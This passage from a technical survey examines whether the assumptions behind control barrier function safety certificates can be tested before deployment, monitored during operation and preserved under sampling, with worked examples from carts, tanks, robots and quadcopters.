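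Wang, Xiao and Zhang also propose a filter that needs no information about the disturbance except that it is bounded. They replace D with a term that grows to infinity at the boundary, so the margin eventually exceeds any finite push. In a simplified version of the settling example with a margin of 0.1/x, the state settles at 0.13 when the push is −0.5, and at 0.02 when it is −5. Both are inside the safe set, but the command has to match the push, so it rises from 0.5 to 5. The theorem puts no limit on the command, so an engineer still has to know how strong the push could be to tell whether a real motor can match it. The filter is also undefined on the boundary and outside it, so it cannot bring the state back from there.

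### Learning constant parameters

An adaptive CBF assumes that the engineer knows the form of the unmodelled effect but not its strength. Kamaldar writes the plant as

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + G(x)u,

where f, F and G are known and θ is a list of unknown constants, such as drag coefficients. The controller updates its estimate of θ from the difference between measured and predicted motion, and the distance to the boundary also affects the update. The method requires a known limit on the size of θ, but the limit can be generous because it only restricts the range of the estimates and does not enter the control law. This is a real advantage over a robust filter, where an overestimate of D directly shrinks the set of permitted commands.

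In exchange, the proof requires F to be correct and θ to stay constant. If drag grows with the square of speed but F contains only a term proportional to speed, no value of θ makes the model right at every speed. Kamaldar suggests treating slow changes in θ as an additional disturbance, and leaves extending the method to slowly varying parameters for future work.

These assumptions can differ widely even for the same physical effect, such as wind. Kamaldar treats the crosswind on a drone as a constant force, while Wang, Xiao and Zhang use gusts as their example of a disturbance too irregular to have a rate of change. A constant may be accurate enough for a short flight in steady wind. In gusty weather, both the constant θ and an observer's rate bound can be wrong, even if the force never exceeds D.

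## Can the model form and the disturbance bound be tested before deployment?

Engineers can test the model form and the disturbance bound before a plant goes into service by recording how it responds to commands and comparing the records with the model. A mismatch proves that at least one assumption is false, but a match supports the assumptions without proving them, because the records cover only certain states, commands and weather, while a certificate covers every state in a region.

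### Model invalidation

Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their models allow for two kinds of error, each with a size limit: an unknown signal w, such as noise or an outside push, and an unknown perturbation Δ of the dynamics. Given a record of commands and measurements, the calculation searches for a w and a Δ within those limits that make the model reproduce the record exactly. If no such pair exists, the record refutes the model. If one exists, the model is consistent with the record, but a later experiment could still refute it. Smith and Doyle call the term "model validation" misleading, since "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

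The calculation assumes nothing about the plant, because it only compares a model with recorded data. However, the model must be linear and the measurements must be in the frequency domain. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) developed a version for measurements taken at successive moments in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation*.

The same approach can produce a disturbance bound. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) computes the smallest bound for which a model is consistent with the data, and proves that adding data can raise this value but never lower it. A bound of 0.3 computed from 100 steps is therefore only a lower limit, and might rise to 0.5 after 1,000 steps.

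A second, more cautious bound covers every sequence of disturbances that could have produced the data. This helps when the sensors do not measure the whole state, because many sequences may then fit the same data. If only one sequence fits, the two bounds are equal. Even the cautious bound covers only disturbances that could have occurred during the recording, so a later disturbance, such as a stronger gust of wind, may exceed it.

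### Testing a plant against its own records

An engineer who has no equations for the plant can compare its new behaviour with its old behaviour. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) replaces the equations with earlier records of the plant, a Lipschitz constant L and bounds on the noise.

Suppose a plant has one state variable and L = 2, and that in earlier records state 0 led to 0 and state 1 led to 1. Without disturbances, the next state from 0.5 must be within 2 × 0.5 = 1 of both results, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a disturbance can shift any step by up to 0.1, the range widens to between −0.2 and 1.2, because disturbances may have affected both the recorded steps and the new one. A new measurement of 1.3 would contradict the assumptions.

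For a longer run, the method checks whether any sequence of states and noise values satisfies all these limits. If none does, the run cannot have come from the same plant under the stated assumptions. Finding such a sequence does not prove that the run came from that plant, because the allowed range at each state includes values that the true plant never produces.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated vehicles. The vehicles steered toward the centre of their group in the earlier records and away from it in 20 new runs. With little earlier data, the method refuted none of the new runs, but it refuted more of them as the data set grew toward 208 points. A false assumption can therefore go undetected because there are few records to compare it with.

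A refutation also depends on L. In the example above, L = 3 would widen the range to between −0.7 and 1.7, which includes the measurement of 1.3. If L is too low, the method can reject runs from the same plant that produced the records. When L is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slope in the data and say that, with enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. But the theorem they cite only limits how often pairs of points exceed the estimated slope, so it doesn't rule out a narrow, very steep bump between samples that affects few pairs.

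### The midpoint test for control-affine form

Authors often assume the control-affine form even when they learn everything else. *Learning Control-Oriented Dynamical Structure from Data* (2023), for example, treats f and the input matrix as unknown but assumes the form. A simple experiment can test this assumption.

At a fixed state x, a control-affine plant changes at the rate r(u) = f(x) + g(x)u. For any two commands u₁ and u₂,

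r((u₁ + u₂)/2) = (r(u₁) + r(u₂))/2.

If the model form holds, the response to the midpoint command must equal the average of the responses to the other two commands. If every measured rate is within η of the true one, the measured midpoint response and the measured average can each be off by up to η, so a gap above 2η between them refutes the form at that state.

The earlier plant with dx/dt = u − 0.5u² has a rate of 0 at commands of 0 and 2, so the average is 0. The midpoint command, 1, produces a rate of 0.5. This gap of 0.5 refutes the model form if η is below 0.25. With commands of 0 and 0.2, the gap is only 0.005, so the measurements must be accurate to within 0.0025. The test works best with large commands, which are also the riskiest to try on an unproven plant.

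Passing the test does not show that the response is affine in the command. For example, a motor might follow commands between −1 and 1 but saturate beyond them. It would pass with commands of −3 and 3, because their responses of −1 and 1 average to 0, which is also the response to the midpoint command of 0. It would fail with commands of 0 and 3, because their responses average to 0.5, while the midpoint command of 1.5 produces 1. A continuous response that passed for every pair of commands at one state would be affine there, but no experiment can try every pair. Passing at one state also doesn't guarantee passing at another, since an aircraft might pass at cruising speed and fail near a stall.

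The three measurements should start from exactly the same state, which is hard to arrange on a real machine. If the starting states are each within ρ of x and the rate has Lipschitz constant L, the threshold rises to 2(η + Lρ). The test of the model form then also depends on a smoothness assumption.

Sampling can also make an affine rate appear nonlinear in the command, because most sensors record the state at intervals and the engineer has to estimate the rate from the change over T seconds. For example, dx/dt = xu is control-affine. If x starts at 1 and u is held constant, the state after T seconds is e^(uT). With T = 0.1, commands of 0, 1 and 2 give estimated rates of 0, 1.052 and 2.214. If these estimates were affine in the command, the middle one would equal the average of the other two, but it is 0.055 lower.

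If each reading of x is accurate to 0.0001, the sensor adds an error of at most 0.002 to each estimated rate. An engineer who allowed only for this error would wrongly reject the form. Shortening the interval to 0.01 seconds reduces the false gap to 0.005 but raises the sensor error to 0.02 per rate, so the test misses any real gap below 0.04. Short intervals work even less well with slow actuators. A brake with a time constant of 0.1 seconds delivers on average about 5% of its final force during the first 0.01 seconds, which leaves very little response to compare.

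*Validation of continuous-time control models by finite experimental data* (1995) gives a method for checking, without estimating rates, whether a continuous-time model with unknown perturbations and signals could have produced the sampled data. The method works for any sampling interval, but only for a particular class of robust control models.

### Why the form and the bound fail together

A disturbance can also cause a gap in the midpoint test. Suppose the model is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d, with |d| ≤ D. Because d may differ between the three measurements, the gap can reach 2(η + D) even if the model's form is right. With perfect sensors, the gap of 0.5 from commands of 0 and 2 rules out an affine model with D below 0.25. An engineer can keep the affine model by raising D to at least 0.25.

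If D is large enough, no measurement can refute the model form. The model dx/dt = u + d with D = 4.5 is consistent with anything the plant u − 0.5u² does under commands between −3 and 3. Smith and Doyle describe the same ambiguity in their own models. An engineer can attribute the whole mismatch to either noise or perturbed dynamics, and in practice has to run many experiments to separate the two. Repeating the same three commands helps because random disturbances tend to average out while the curvature in the response remains, but this only works if the disturbances are independent and average zero.

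Some of this ambiguity does not affect a safety proof, which requires only that the plant's motion never differ from the model's by more than D, whatever the cause. If that bound holds for every relevant state and command, the certificate is valid even though the plant is not affine.

A disturbance bound that fits the records can be too small if commands in operation go beyond the recorded ones. If the recorded commands never exceed 1 in size, a bound of 0.5 accounts for all the data. Commands of up to 3 require a bound of 4.5, which leaves the filter with no usable command at the boundary, as in the earlier example of an affine fit. A designer who raises the bound to keep the affine form consistent with these larger commands therefore loses the certificate.

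### What 3,000 clean residuals show

Suppose the engineer has settled on a model and a bound D. A residual is the difference between the measured motion and the model's prediction over one step. The engineer records 3,000 residuals, and none exceeds D.

If the residuals are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for the 3,000 random pairs of states in the earlier test of a slope bound. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of steps exceed D. For a controller that takes 100 steps per second, that still allows one exceedance every 10 seconds.

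Stronger claims need much more data. The engineer needs about three hours of data without an exceedance to show, with the same confidence, that exceedances happen less than once an hour on average, and about 30,000 hours to show that they happen less than once in 10,000 hours. The calculation also gives no limit on the size of an exceedance, which determines how far the plant might leave the safe set.

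It is also doubtful that the residuals are independent. At 100 steps per second, 3,000 residuals take only 30 seconds to record. If each gust lasts two seconds, the recording contains about 15 gusts. If those gusts are independent and none exceeds the bound, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 18% of gusts exceed it.

*Staying on Spec* (2026), which includes a maritime case study, sets its disturbance limits at the observed extremes when data are scarce and treats every value between them as equally likely. This is practical for simulation, but the simulated disturbances can never exceed those already seen. With 50 independent recordings of one disturbance, a new value falls outside the observed range about 4% of the time on average.

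### Scenario optimisation

Engineers can avoid proving the model form or a hard disturbance bound by accepting a probabilistic guarantee. Scenario optimisation fits a model's error allowance to recorded runs and bounds the probability that a new run will fall outside it.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts from a model that may be wrong and places adjustable limits on the errors in its starting state, commands, motion and measurements. A linear program then finds the smallest limits that allow the model to reproduce every recorded run. The model must be smooth but need not be control-affine, and one of the paper's examples is a quadrotor whose thrust depends on the square of each rotor command.

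With n independent runs and d adjustable limits, the average probability that the model can reproduce a new run is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

At most d of the n runs determine the solution, and removing any other run would leave it unchanged. If a new run does not fit this solution, it is one of the runs that determine the solution for all n + 1. Since the runs are independent draws from the same source, the chance that the new run is one of those is at most d/(n + 1).

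A second formula gives a confidence level for a particular data set. For a pendulum with five adjustable limits and 500 runs, it gives more than 99.9999% confidence that the model can reproduce a new run with probability at least 95%. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. With a single adjustable limit, the formula reduces to the calculation for 3,000 residuals, so an engineer can set D to the largest observed residual and still make the same claim.

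Lützow and colleagues checked the confidence formula on the simulated pendulum, whose rod was 5% longer than the model's. The result fell below the promised level in 5 of 2,400 repetitions, while the theory allowed up to 24. They also fitted a model to 200 recorded runs of a six-joint industrial robot arm. That model could reproduce about 98% of unseen runs, compared with a guaranteed average of 97%.

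Each robot run lasted half a second, so a failure rate of 2% means about one failure every 25 seconds of motion. The unseen runs are good evidence that the formula works, but they came from the same collection of recordings as the fitting data, so they do not show how the model would perform with a heavier load or a new task. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions.

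The method usually accounts for a modelling error by widening the limits. It can refute a model only if the designer has ruled out some kind of error. For example, if the designer allows no error in the equation that links angle to angular velocity, one measured step that violates the equation can leave the linear program without a solution.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs even less structure. The engineer gives each run a score, such as the largest difference between the model and the plant during the run. The engineer then sorts the scores from n calibration runs from lowest to highest and, for a failure probability α, uses the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the bound.

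With 99 runs and α = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest score. A new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old scores, so it is at or below the bound with probability at least 90%. This requires exchangeable runs, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable. The argument does not assume a Lipschitz constant, a particular noise distribution or an affine plant.

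The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a bound that is too low. With 200 calibration runs, a standard correction uses the 198th smallest score instead of the 181st, so that we can be 95% confident that the bound in use covers at least 90% of future runs.

Li and colleagues use the absence of distribution shift as an example of a proper assumption, because tests can detect a difference between calibration data and operating data. If the two differ, the conformal guarantee no longer applies. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms as possible causes of shift for vehicles. A designer can reduce these risks by collecting more varied data, but the controller can also cause a shift.

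### When the controller changes its own data

A pedestrian may cross in front of a slow car but wait for a fast one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain a circular problem. The car's plan depends on how unpredictable pedestrians were in the calibration data. If the plan changes, the pedestrians respond differently, and the old data no longer describe them.

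The same thing can happen without any other people or vehicles, because a new controller visits different states and issues different commands, where the model's error may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case in which a conformal bound turns a safe system into an unsafe one. The model is dx/dt = u, but the plant obeys

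dx/dt = −(1 + x)u.

The safe set is x ≥ 0, and every run starts between 0 and 1. During calibration, the controller always commands −0.3, which moves the plant away from the boundary, so every run is safe. Over two-second runs, the 90% conformal bound on the model's error is about 1.34.

A CBF filter that uses this bound and α(h) = 0.5h requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. Such a command pushes the state away from danger in the model but toward danger in the plant, so every run leaves the safe set within about 0.75 seconds. At the boundary, the model's error is about 2.68, twice the bound that was supposed to cover 90% of runs.

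This example is extreme because the model has the direction of the input wrong, and a second calibration command would have exposed the mistake. But the conformal calculation was correct for the data used, and the engineer could not have detected the mistake from it.

In a more realistic simulation, a robot moved through a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the plant rotated the robot's commands by up to 32 degrees near an obstacle. The error bound was meant to cover at least 90% of runs.

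| Method | Runs covered by the error bound | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate after each controller update | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate and add a correction | 99.8% | 100% |

The two simpler methods missed the coverage target, yet the robot stayed safe in every run. A CBF filter is designed for an error in the worst direction, so an error larger than the bound may be harmless if it points another way. These results refute the coverage guarantee but don't show that the simpler controllers were dangerous. Calibrating once worked well on a simulated pendulum.

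The correction limits how much the model's error can grow when the controller changes. Suppose the current margin is 2, new data suggest 1.6, and each unit of change in the margin can alter the error by at most 0.3. The method then sets the next margin to about 1.69, which covers the 1.6 plus the 0.3 × 0.31 that the error could grow when the margin drops by 0.31.

To justify the figure of 0.3, however, the designer needs Lipschitz constants for the plant, the model and the controller, and the limit computed from them can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from data instead, but this raises the same problem as estimating any other smoothness bound. The correction for a changing controller therefore brings back one of the structural assumptions that conformal prediction had removed.

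Another remedy is to repeat the calibration as the controller changes. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, does this and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, it raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such convergence does not guarantee coverage after each update, and that methods which adjust their bounds during operation control only the long-run average error rate.

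Another option is to give more weight to calibration runs that resemble runs under the new controller. This requires the ratio between a run's probabilities under the new and old controllers, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as difficult to evaluate in practice, especially with many variables. Its method sets an upper limit on the ratio and keeps the new controller within it. This avoids estimating the ratio but limits how far the new controller can depart from the old one.

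### World models for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar proofs for AI systems in general. A verifier would prove that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The proof would depend on the world model just as a CBF proof depends on f, g and D, and tests could refute the model but not confirm it for untried situations. The control methods of 2025 and 2026 do not remove this difficulty. Lützow and colleagues obtained a probability for half-second motions of one robot arm under familiar conditions, and the correction for a controller that changes its own data needs Lipschitz constants. A world model for a general AI system would also have to describe people who react to the system, as the pedestrian reacts to the car, and nobody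 has a comparable constant for people's reactions. Designers could allow for more uncertainty in the model, which would make it harder to refute, but the verifier could then prove fewer actions safe.

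## Can a running system detect that an assumption has failed?

Tests before deployment cover only recorded conditions, but a running system produces new measurements at every step. A monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller, can compare each measurement with what the assumptions allow. If the two disagree, a fallback controller takes over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a monitor should check the assumptions behind the proof instead of looking for anomalies in general.

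### Deriving the check from the proof

Checking safety directly doesn't work, because by the time a tank has overflowed it is too late to act. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, instead derive an earlier check from the verified model. Their example is a tank with water level x and maximum level m. The controller chooses a net inflow f at least once every ε seconds, and the model is dx/dt = f. Suppose the monitor reads a level of x and then, t seconds later, a level of x⁺. The proof covers this step if

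- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the chosen flow cannot overfill the tank before the next decision;
- x⁺ = x + ft, so the level changed as the model predicts;
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time;
- x and x⁺ are both nonnegative.

With m = 10, ε = 1 and x = 9, an inflow of 0.5 should raise the level to 9.5 after one second. A reading of 9.7 fails the check before the tank is full.

A theorem prover generates these conditions automatically. It starts from the statement that some run of the model connects the two readings, then converts this to plain arithmetic through steps it proves correct. This slow work is done before deployment, so the running system only has to evaluate a formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time by plugging in measurements.

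ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators, so the system can replace a bad one. A model monitor compares the plant's motion with the model after the command has run. A prediction monitor checks whether the current command would stay safe until the next decision even if the plant deviated from the model by up to a set disturbance bound. Someone still has to justify that bound. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if the deviation is unlimited.

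### Sensor noise and false alarms

With a real sensor, x⁺ almost never equals x + ft exactly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore allows each reading to be wrong by up to Δ. The simplest version accepts two consecutive readings if the model allows a transition between some pair of true levels, each within Δ of its reading. This misses slow drift. With Δ = 0.1, an unmodelled inflow that raises the level by 0.2 per step can pass every check, although it adds 20 over 100 steps. A better version keeps a range of possible true levels and updates it with each reading, so small errors in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm.

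In simulations with random actuator disturbances, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With noisy sensors, 6% of the steps that passed the water-tank monitor were violations, and the monitor raised false alarms on 7% of the steps that complied with the model. In a train-control model, the monitor missed no violations but raised false alarms on 2% of compliant steps. At ten checks per second, that is a false alarm about every five seconds, which is far too often if each one stops the train.

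Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the monitor checks 100 times per second. A threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 4 seconds, and a threshold of five gives one about every 5 hours. But if a fault makes the error grow steadily, the error takes two-thirds longer to reach the higher threshold.

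### Combining several uncertain monitors

Some assumptions concern quantities that the system cannot measure directly, so a monitor can only estimate how likely those assumptions are to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) presents a method for combining such estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. The method first calibrates each monitor on recorded runs, so that assumptions given 80% confidence hold about 80% of the time. It then combines the calibrated confidences. If a proof needs two assumptions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is the product, 0.72.

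Researchers tested whether monitors could detect failed assumptions in two simulated systems with neural controllers. In 2,002 runs, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and about half the hills were steeper than the proof allowed. In 194 runs, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam and limit its turns. For each system, one monitor estimated whether the proof covered the starting or current conditions, and another tested whether recent motion fitted the model.

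The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Each score is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

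The Bayesian combination needs recordings of both monitors together, while the product allows engineers to develop each monitor separately. On average, the product's confidence differed from the actual rate of safe outcomes by 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the vehicle. Its largest overstatement of safety at any confidence level was about 18 points in both cases. Calibrating more cautiously removed the overstatement for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final judgment of safety, which seems right given these errors.

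They also say that treating the assumptions as independent is cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. The reverse appears to be true when the probabilities are multiplied. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81. If they always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9, so the product is too cautious. If they never fail together, both hold with probability 0.8, so the product is slightly too optimistic. For confidences this high, poor calibration matters more than dependence.

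### Checking a learned certificate during operation

A monitor can also check the certificate itself. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify a neural barrier function only over the states the plant could reach soon, which takes much less computation than verifying it everywhere. If the system needs h seconds to respond safely and the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds. The 2ε allows one interval to compute the result and another until the next result arrives. For a cart that needs 2 seconds to stop, with readings every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds.

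Henzinger and colleagues applied the monitor to a satellite rendezvous task and report that it detected certificate violations with little extra computation. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, but it assumes control-affine dynamics and a predicted region that is certain to contain the plant's motion. If the cart's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the cart may leave that region and reach states the monitor didn't check.

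### Keeping several models and discarding the wrong ones

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. At every step, the learned controller may choose only actions that are safe under all remaining candidates. The system then discards any candidate that the resulting motion contradicts. Discarding candidates gives the controller more actions to choose from, so one version of the algorithm chooses safe actions that help tell the candidates apart.

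Suppose a cart's brakes might deliver 100%, 80% or 60% of the commanded deceleration, and a full command is for 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the stopping distances are 2, 2.5 and 3.3 metres, so the cart must at first stay at least 3.3 metres from the wall. If a command for 0.5 metres per second squared slows the cart at 0.4, only the 80% case fits, and 2.5 metres is enough at that speed.

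The theorem guarantees safety if the true model is among the candidates and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining candidate. Eliminating every wrong model also requires safe actions that reveal how those models differ from the true one. In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method. The experiments were designed with the true model among the candidates, so they do not show what happens when it is missing.

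If the true model is not among the candidates, discarding candidates can leave the cart too little room to stop. Suppose the brakes follow commands accurately up to 0.8 but cannot brake any harder. A test at 0.5 then leaves only the 100% model, which reduces the required distance from 3.3 metres to 2, although the cart needs 2.5. If the brakes instead deliver 50% of each command, the same test contradicts all three candidates. The published algorithm permits every action that is safe under all remaining models, so with no models left it permits every action. An implementation should switch to a fallback in that case, although the fallback would have no safety proof either.

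### The slack that a late alarm requires

A monitor helps only if the system can still recover when the alarm sounds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls it a common error to confuse states that are still safe with states from which the fallback can recover. For example, a cart that is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance has not yet collided, but an alarm at that point comes too late for it to stop.

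If a failed assumption lets h fall at a rate of up to r, and detecting the failure and switching to the fallback controller takes T seconds, the certificate needs at least rT of slack when the failure begins. A cart moving at 2 metres per second with T = 0.3 needs 0.6 metres in addition to the fallback's stopping distance.

Some failures stay hidden until the safety action begins. Brakes limited to 80% of full strength work normally during gentle braking. The shortfall appears only under full braking, when the system is already braking as hard as it can, so the designer must reserve the extra stopping distance beforehand. This reserve grows with the square of the speed, from 0.5 metres at 2 metres per second to 12.5 metres at 10 metres per second.

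A brief full-braking test far from the wall can reveal the problem in time. If each speed reading is accurate to 0.02 metres per second, noise can shift the measured change in speed between two readings by up to 0.04. The monitor must ignore discrepancies up to that size to avoid false alarms. Noise can also hide 0.04 of a real discrepancy, so the monitor is certain to detect the fault only once the real discrepancy reaches about 0.08. With a braking shortfall of 0.2 metres per second squared, that takes about 0.4 seconds. The test slows the cart, however, and does not rule out a later fault or a more slippery section of track.

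### Fallbacks that share the failed assumption

The fallback often depends on the same hardware and model as the controller it replaces. For the cart, both the safety filter and an emergency stop use the brakes. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 theorem on recovering from a model violation is similarly limited, because it assumes that the fallback starts from the state before the violation and that the plant then follows the model. By the time a running system detects the violation, it has already moved past that state, and the violation is a reason to doubt that the plant will follow the model.

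A bounded deviation is easier to handle because a prediction monitor can leave a margin for it in advance. A separate emergency brake also helps if it does not fail for the same reasons as the main one. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the fallback to have larger input limits than the learned controller, arguing that the fallback otherwise cannot undo what that controller did. This requirement is too strict for the cart, which can stop safely with the same brakes if the fallback starts early enough.

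Monitors also depend on assumptions. The 2018 method assumes that sensor errors never exceed Δ, and monitors based on conformal prediction need operating conditions to match the calibration data.

### Which of the four assumptions can a monitor check?

Disturbance bounds are the easiest to monitor because every step gives a new residual to compare with the bound, and a disturbance observer can keep a running estimate of the disturbance. A small excess often pushes the plant out of the safe set only gradually, which leaves time to respond. The main exception is a sudden push when the plant is already near the boundary.

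A monitor can only partly check assumptions about actuation. It can detect a wrong input matrix when the controller issues varied commands, but it cannot confirm an input limit unless the controller commands the actuators to reach it. Testing the actuators at full strength helps, as long as the plant can safely undergo the tests.

A running system can also only partly check the control-affine form. If the form is wrong, the residual changes with the command, and the monitor can count this error toward the disturbance bound. But the error may be small until the filter issues a large command, which usually happens near the boundary. For the earlier plant with dx/dt = u − 0.5u², the error at a command of 0.3 is a hundredth of the error at 3.

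A running system can hardly check a Lipschitz bound. A monitor observes only the states the plant passes through, so it can detect a violation only after the plant has reached a region where the dynamics change faster than the bound allows. To warn earlier, the monitor would have to predict the plant's behaviour at states it has not visited, which itself requires a smoothness bound.

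## Do sampling, computer arithmetic and sensing preserve the guarantee?

A certificate can fail even on a plant that satisfies all four structural assumptions, because the computer never runs exactly the controller in the proof. Zhang, Walters and Xu (2021), in *Control Barrier Function Meets Interval Analysis*, list three conditions that a CBF filter depends on: it updates its command continuously, it receives the exact state, and the actuators deliver exactly what it commands. A verified neural network also depends on the computer's arithmetic matching the arithmetic in the proof.

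### The time between two commands

A digital controller measures the state every T seconds and holds its command until the next measurement. Suppose T = 0.1 and the cart is 10.5 metres from the wall, approaching at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop and h = 0.5. With α(h) = 20h, the filter lets it coast. A continuous filter would start braking an instant later, but the digital one lets the cart coast another metre before the next measurement. The cart is then 9.5 metres from the wall and still needs 10 to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 2.2 metres per second.

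An extra margin in the filter's constraint can prevent this. Write q(x, u) for ∇h·f + ∇h·g u + α(h), which has to stay nonnegative. Suppose that q changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, whatever the command, and that the state never moves faster than Δ. In T seconds the state moves at most TΔ, so q falls by at most LTΔ. If the filter requires

∇h·f + ∇h·g u + α(h) ≥ LTΔ

at each measurement, the original inequality holds at every moment until the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove this result. It is the covering argument again, with moments in time as the check points. L depends on how sharply f and g change, so the margin needs the kind of smoothness bound that data cannot confirm.

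The margin can also be larger than necessary. Suppose a robot sets its own velocity, up to 5 metres per second, with h = x, α(h) = 5h and T = 0.1. Both L and Δ are 5, so the margin is 2.5, and the filter stops the robot half a metre from the wall. Without the margin, the robot would still never reach the wall, because the filter would let it cover at most half the remaining distance in each interval.

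Breeden and colleagues derive a tighter condition from a bound η on how fast dh/dt can fall during an interval. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh/T + ½Tη, with γ between 0 and 1.

After τ seconds, h is then at least (1 − γτ/T)h + ½ητ(T − τ), and neither term is negative. The new margin, ½Tη, is at most half of LTΔ. For the robot, dh/dt is constant while the command is constant, so η is zero and the filter needs no margin as long as the gain in α is at most 1/T, which is 10. The same limit works for the approaching cart if its commands range from coasting to full braking, because h falls more and more slowly under a constant braking command. The gain of 20 in the crash example was twice this limit.

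Zhang and colleagues compute the margin during operation by bounding where the plant could go before the next measurement. The margin also covers errors in the measured state and in the delivered command. In 2021 they tested it on a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, which had to follow a set path inside a box 1 metre wide, 1 metre deep and 0.6 metres high. At 50 commands per second, the ordinary filter let the quadcopter leave the box at some extreme points. The filter with the margin kept it inside at 50 and 100 commands per second.

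These flights lasted only about 20 seconds each, and they do not show how much of the violation came from sampling rather than the other errors. Computing the margin also takes time. For the quadcopter it took 0.005 seconds on average, but in a simulation of a mass on a spring it took about 0.02 seconds, the whole interval between commands.

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee. Because continuous control is generally impossible on real robots that hold each command, *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) guarantees safety only at the moments of measurement. A robot moving at 10 metres per second could meet this guarantee and still hit a half-metre post between measurements taken a tenth of a second apart. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a positive constant, or margin, to a similar condition so that the guarantee also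 covers the time between measurements. According to *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), if holding the command causes small enough errors, the plant stays in a slightly enlarged set, much as it does under a small disturbance. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the margin approach to teams of cooperating agents.

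### Commands that jump or do not exist

The CBF theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller because otherwise the plant's equations may have several solutions, some of them unsafe. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the controller commands u = −√|x|. The command is zero at the boundary, so the boundary test passes. But starting from x = 0, the state can either stay at 0 or leave the safe set along x = −t²/4, and both motions satisfy the equation. The theorem does not cover this controller because the slope of √|x| is infinite at zero, so the controller is not Lipschitz there.

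A safety filter can break this requirement even when h is a valid CBF. As before, a is ∇h·f + α(h) and b is ∇h·g. If the learned controller proposes zero and a is negative, the filter's command has size |a|/‖b‖. Near a state where a and b are both zero, this ratio can approach different values from different directions. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023) prove in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* that if h and α are smooth enough, the filter is Lipschitz near every state in the safe set where a and b are not both zero.

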